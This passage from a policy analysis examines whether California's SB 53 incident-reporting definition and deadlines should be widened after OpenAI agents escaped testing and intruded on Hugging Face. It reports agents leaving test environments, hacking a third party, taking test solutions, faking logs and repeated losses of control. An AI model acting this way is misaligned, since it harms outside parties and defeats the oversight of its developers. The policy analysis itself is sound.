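Three months later the state sued OpenAI, apparently under other laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced the suit on 16 November, according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). The caption of the complaint cites section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, which prohibits unfair competition, and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which concerns public nuisance, but not SB 53. A claim under section 17200 can rest on violations of other statutes, so the caption alone does not rule out a role for SB 53. The central allegations,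 however, are that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and endangered the public by testing dangerous models without adequate monitoring.

The California Attorney General's Office also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. SB 53 required OpenAI to report those losses of control only if somebody was hurt or the conditions on deception were met. The state had to subpoena the information, after a victim had made one of the attacks public.

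### New York, Illinois and the European Union

California, New York (under the RAISE Act) and Illinois (under SB 315) have all enacted incident reporting for frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York and Illinois share California's definition of a critical safety incident, so a theft of weights that hurts nobody is not reportable in any of the three states. New York's deadline is 72 hours, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, compared with California's ordinary deadline of 15 days. A developer that has to report the same incident in both states will in practice work to New York's deadline, and could send California its report on the same day.

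The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models sets reporting deadlines that vary with the severity of the incident. The EU's rules also seem to cover a wider range of events. OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face intrusion, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, but California officials found that the same event fell below their threshold. OpenAI may not have been required to notify the EU, since companies sometimes report out of caution. GovAI also notes that the EU requires neither an independent investigation after a report nor routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

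### Whether 15 days is too long

The argument for a shorter deadline is that AI agents work fast. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days. A report on the fifteenth day would have come long after it ended, too late to help anyone else the same agents might have attacked. An authority that gets an early warning, even an incomplete one, can tell likely targets to check their systems. An early report also wouldn't take much work, since California asks for only four items and allows amendments.

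The opposing argument is that a developer should contain the problem before reporting it. The engineers who can stop a runaway agent are often the people who would have to explain it, and their first explanation may be wrong. The main facts of the Hugging Face intrusion took about six weeks to emerge, from the first disclosure in mid-July to the evidence of faked logs in late August. A report written within 72 hours would have missed most of them. An early report might also describe a security hole that the developer has not yet closed.

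Developers also have legal reasons to wait. Hoefer notes that a candid report of what failed, and what engineers knew at the time, could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. California's confidentiality rule blocks requests for these reports under the Public Records Act, but it does not prevent the Attorney General, who enforces the penalties, from using a report against the company that filed it. A very short deadline might lead lawyers to remove anything useful from reports and cause more disputes about the date of discovery.

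These are good reasons not to require a full explanation within three days, but they are much weaker reasons not to require a brief notice followed by a fuller report once the developer has contained the problem. California could adopt this two-step reporting without changing what counts as an incident, but it would gain little early warning as long as most of the definition requires harm to have occurred.

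## Proposals to widen the definition, and the objections

The main criticism of SB 53's definition is that it requires reports too late. Three of the four kinds of incident require harm, and Arnold and Llerena argue that a law limited to deaths and enormous losses gives the government little information that it would not get anyway. The fourth kind, a model deceiving its developer, requires no harm, but the developer must know that the deception occurred and that the model's conduct shows a greater risk of catastrophe. Often only an investigation can establish either. Arnold and Llerena object that incident reports are meant to uncover such facts, so it makes little sense to require the facts before a report.

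The Hugging Face intrusion supports the complaint about deception, because the evidence of faked logs came from an outside investigation that OpenAI could have refused to allow. The complaint about harm is a little overstated. A single injury counts if it results from stolen weights or a loss of control, and the police may know that a warehouse worker was injured without knowing that a frontier model was directing the robot. Even so, GovAI observes that the public learned of this year's incidents only from independent researchers, AI companies, their victims and government evaluators.

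OES argues that the Act was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. One of the Legislature's findings, in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), gives this some support because it links incident reporting to the "post-deployment impacts" of AI, and OpenAI's agents were still in testing. But the Act also requires the reporting form to record whether an incident involved internal use, so the Legislature must have expected some reports about unreleased models. In any case, the critics are not asking for every incident to be reportable. A cybersecurity incident such as an agent's unprompted attack on another company reveals something about the model, unlike the theft of an employee's laptop.

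Tara Gallegos, a spokesperson for Governor Newsom, told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". This is only partly true of incident reporting, because the Act's yearly review doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident. Changing the definition would take a new bill, and the Act has no provision that prompts one.

### What each proposal would make reportable

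On 3 August 2026, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a rule forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, made its own request on 21 August. In a LinkedIn post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it asked the state to amend the Act by "requiring monitoring of frontier models under training or evaluation" for potential serious incidents, meaning conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information.

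This wording would create a duty to monitor but no express duty to report the findings. If the Legislature made the same conduct reportable, the Hugging Face intrusion would qualify, because the agents took test solutions from the company. But the requirement about confidential information would exclude some worse events, such as an agent shutting down a hospital's network without opening a file. An attack by an agent on its own developer would also be excluded, because the developer is not a third party.

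The word "could" also makes OpenAI's request broad. Read literally, it might cover successful hacking tests in which nothing went wrong, because an agent that breaks into a practice copy of commercial software has shown conduct that could work against a real company.

Arnold and Llerena would base the definition on the purpose of reporting, so an event would be reportable if it is likely to change what the government or the public understands about AI risks. They suggest three signs of this: the event was unexpected, it indicates advanced capabilities in a dangerous field such as biology or hacking, or it demonstrates a failure of safety or security. The theft of a model or a loss of control would be reportable even if nobody was hurt. Loss of control or deception would be enough on its own to require a report, but an event could be reportable without either.

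The Hugging Face intrusion clearly meets this test because it showed all three signs. A surprisingly high score on a biology evaluation would also meet it, though few people would call that an incident. The test also depends on what the government already knows, so an event that is reportable in January could be routine by June. Arnold and Llerena accept this and want an agency to have narrow authority to revise the rules as understanding improves. Their test seems better suited to guiding that agency than to serving as the legal definition, because a developer cannot easily judge what would surprise OES.

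GovAI's recommendations go furthest and would extend mandatory reporting to near misses, and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. That would cover the Hugging Face intrusion whether or not the agents had deceived anyone. It would also cover an agent that tried to leave its test environment and failed, if regulators counted the attempt as a near miss.

Several of GovAI's other recommendations address what happened after the intrusion. It wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. In this case, OpenAI set the limits of the investigation into its own agents. GovAI also wants more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer. With these, Hugging Face would have learned sooner whose agents had attacked it. Developers would also have to preserve specified data, plan how to fix failures and share the lessons with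 the rest of the industry.

The Carnegie report is more cautious about timing. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues warn that early rules may entrench bad policy and late ones may leave society exposed. They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for better rules. They say California will have to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents, and that public bodies should be able to verify what companies tell them. They count unauthorized access to outside databases among the risks that are no longer hypothetical, so the Hugging Face intrusion would presumably count as a serious incident, though a failed escape from a test environment probably would not. Their concern with triage would matter more under a wider definition, because OES would have to pick out the few urgent reports from many minor ones.

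### Whether SB 1047 would have covered the intrusion

Senator Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047, his vetoed 2024 bill, would have covered the intrusion, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". The bill's wording on incident reporting supports his view but leaves some doubt.

SB 1047 required a report when one of four listed causes "demonstrably" increased the risk of critical harm. The intrusion fits two of them. The agents acted autonomously in a way no user had requested, and their escape from the test environment looks like a critical failure of the controls on them. OpenAI would not have needed to find any deception.

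But under SB 1047, every one of those pathways also required the incident to increase risk. OpenAI could have argued that the theft of test answers revealed an existing danger without increasing it. This requirement was arguably harder to satisfy than SB 53's, under which the model's conduct need only demonstrate an increased risk. The best reply is that agents skilled at hacking, with internet access that nobody meant them to have, make a serious attack more likely while they are uncontained. A developer also could not wait for proof, since a reasonable belief was enough. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to notify the Attorney General.

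SB 1047 might have made more difference before the attack, because it would have required annual outside audits of safety practices. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, told Mission Local that the bill would have let the state start setting up mandatory audits and oblige companies to do more against losses of control.

### What the state has recommended

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26 on 18 September 2026. In paragraph 3(d), he asked the Government Operations Agency for recommendations on updating the definition of critical safety incidents to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents". These were to include those that large frontier developers had recently reported, so the Hugging Face intrusion would be covered. Newsom asked for advice on feasibility and likely effect, and the order did not itself change what companies must report.

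Paragraph 3(d) does not mention stolen weights. If thieves copy a model and nobody is hurt, the developer has lost control of a file, but the model itself has done nothing. An amendment that closely followed the paragraph could therefore keep the injury condition that drew the sharpest criticism when the Act passed.

After consulting OES and four outside experts, the agency published its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. The report recommends expanding the reporting of safety incidents to government agencies and cutting the ordinary deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Companies would still have 24 hours to report "imminent catastrophic risks" (quoted in Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI*, 2026).

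If a bill used that phrase and "catastrophic" kept its meaning in SB 53, an imminent threat to one hospital patient would fall under the 48-hour rule. Today, such a threat can trigger the 24-hour rule.

A wider definition would have done more than a shorter deadline to warn California about OpenAI's agents. If OpenAI had discovered the incident only on 21 July, when it announced its role, a report within 48 hours would have reached OES after the news was public. But if the rule had covered harmless losses of control, and OpenAI had noticed the agents' first escape in time, the deadline could have run from that escape, before they attacked Hugging Face.

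Other parts of the agency's report could help with investigations. The state would require independent safety testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The agency also suggests that officials consider assigning evaluations to auditors, so that companies no longer choose their own auditors. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, which might otherwise stop working with them.

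The table applies the existing law, SB 1047 and the main proposals to three events. The entries for OpenAI assume that the Legislature would require reports of the conduct OpenAI describes.

| | Hugging Face intrusion | Weights stolen, nobody hurt | Agent tries to leave a test environment and fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, now in force | No, according to OES | No | No, unless the conditions on deception are met |
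| SB 1047, vetoed | Probably | Probably | Probably not |
| OpenAI's request | Yes | No | Only if the attempt could have breached a third party |
| Arnold and Llerena | Yes | Yes | If it was unexpected or revealing |
| GovAI | Yes | Perhaps, as a near miss | Yes, if it counts as a near miss |
| Executive order, paragraph 3(d) | Yes | No | Unclear |

Only the first row is law. In September, Newsom signed bills on AI auditors and independent verification organizations, but they do not change the definition of a critical safety incident. Legislators can propose new bills from 7 December 2026, when they return to Sacramento. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to work with them to put "full incident reporting" into law. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that AVERI, a nonprofit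 that works on outside audits of frontier AI, urged Newsom to act sooner by calling a special session or using his existing powers. For now, developers must still use the four descriptions as enacted to decide whether they have to report.

### Objections to a wider duty

A wider definition could bring OES more reports than it can use, and the Act requires it to review every report from a developer. The state's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges 80-odd losses of control, which gives a rough idea of the numbers. If five developers each reported 80 such events a year, OES would receive 400 reports, or about eight a week. A small team could read that many short forms.

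Near misses could far outnumber actual incidents. Agents can make thousands of hacking attempts in a few days, so a rule that required a separate report for each blocked attempt would be useless. The state could instead require one report per episode and let developers summarize minor events periodically. Arnold and Llerena favor periodic reports for much of this information, and suggest that developers send a simple notice first when a fuller report would interfere with containing the problem.

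Vague wording is a harder problem. SB 53 doesn't define "loss of control," but this rarely matters now because the injury condition settles most cases. Without that condition, the decision would depend on the phrase alone. A developer might have to decide whether it lost control of an agent that ignored a command for two seconds, or deleted a file it had been told to keep. Trade groups complained of vague triggers in 2025, and their complaint would be stronger against such a rule than it was against the enacted one. Observable events would make better triggers, such as an agent entering someone else's computer system without permission, an agent running on after its developer tried to shut it down, or an outsider copying the weights. Such a list would miss some new kinds of failure, which is a good reason to let an agency add to it.

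A wider duty to report might also discourage companies from looking for incidents. Anthropic found its models' three intrusions by reviewing its evaluation logs, and a company that never checked would have had nothing to report. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a duty to report arises only from risk assessments, and the law sets no minimum standard for those assessments, companies have a reason to skip them or do them badly. Combining a wider duty to report with OpenAI's proposed duty to monitor would work better than either alone, because a company could no longer avoid reports by not looking.

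GovAI proposes testing safe harbors to encourage candor. These would protect a company from some legal consequences if it reports early and honestly. It is hard to decide how much protection to give. If a safe harbor had shielded OpenAI from the state's lawsuit, the company might have disclosed more and sooner, but California would have given up its main way of holding the company to account. A narrower version could waive the penalty for late reporting and leave other claims alone.

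The cost of monitoring may favor established companies. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, says OpenAI's proposal could create a regulatory "moat" by making smaller competitors pay for more staff and technology, though he adds that the rules might still be necessary. OpenAI wrote to Newsom in 2025 that large firms can absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot". It has since expanded its monitoring during training and evaluations, so a legal duty to do this would probably cost it less than it would cost a newcomer.

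This objection is much stronger against a duty to monitor than against a duty to report. Filling in a four-item form costs very little, and any company subject to SB 53 has already paid for or begun a training run of more than 10^26 operations. The state could scale the monitoring requirements to a company's size, but a small developer's agents can break into a hospital's computer systems as easily as OpenAI's can.

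Some opponents think the federal government should do this work. Representative Ro Khanna told Mission Local that he did not regret opposing SB 1047 and that regulation is better done at the federal level. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues more narrowly that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems, because no state can fully match its expertise, resources and access. Arnold and Llerena largely agree where national security is at stake.

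These are good arguments for federal testing, and perhaps for federal investigation of the worst incidents. They are weaker arguments against state reporting, since OES does not need classified knowledge to receive a notice and may already forward reports to the federal government. There is also no binding federal system to replace state reporting. The practices that three federal agencies issued in October 2026 cover near misses during training and evaluation, but they are voluntary. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, expects a chance to pass a national law when a new Congress arrives in early 2027, according to The Next Web. If Congress passes one, SB 53's federal-standard route could spare developers from reporting the same incident twice.
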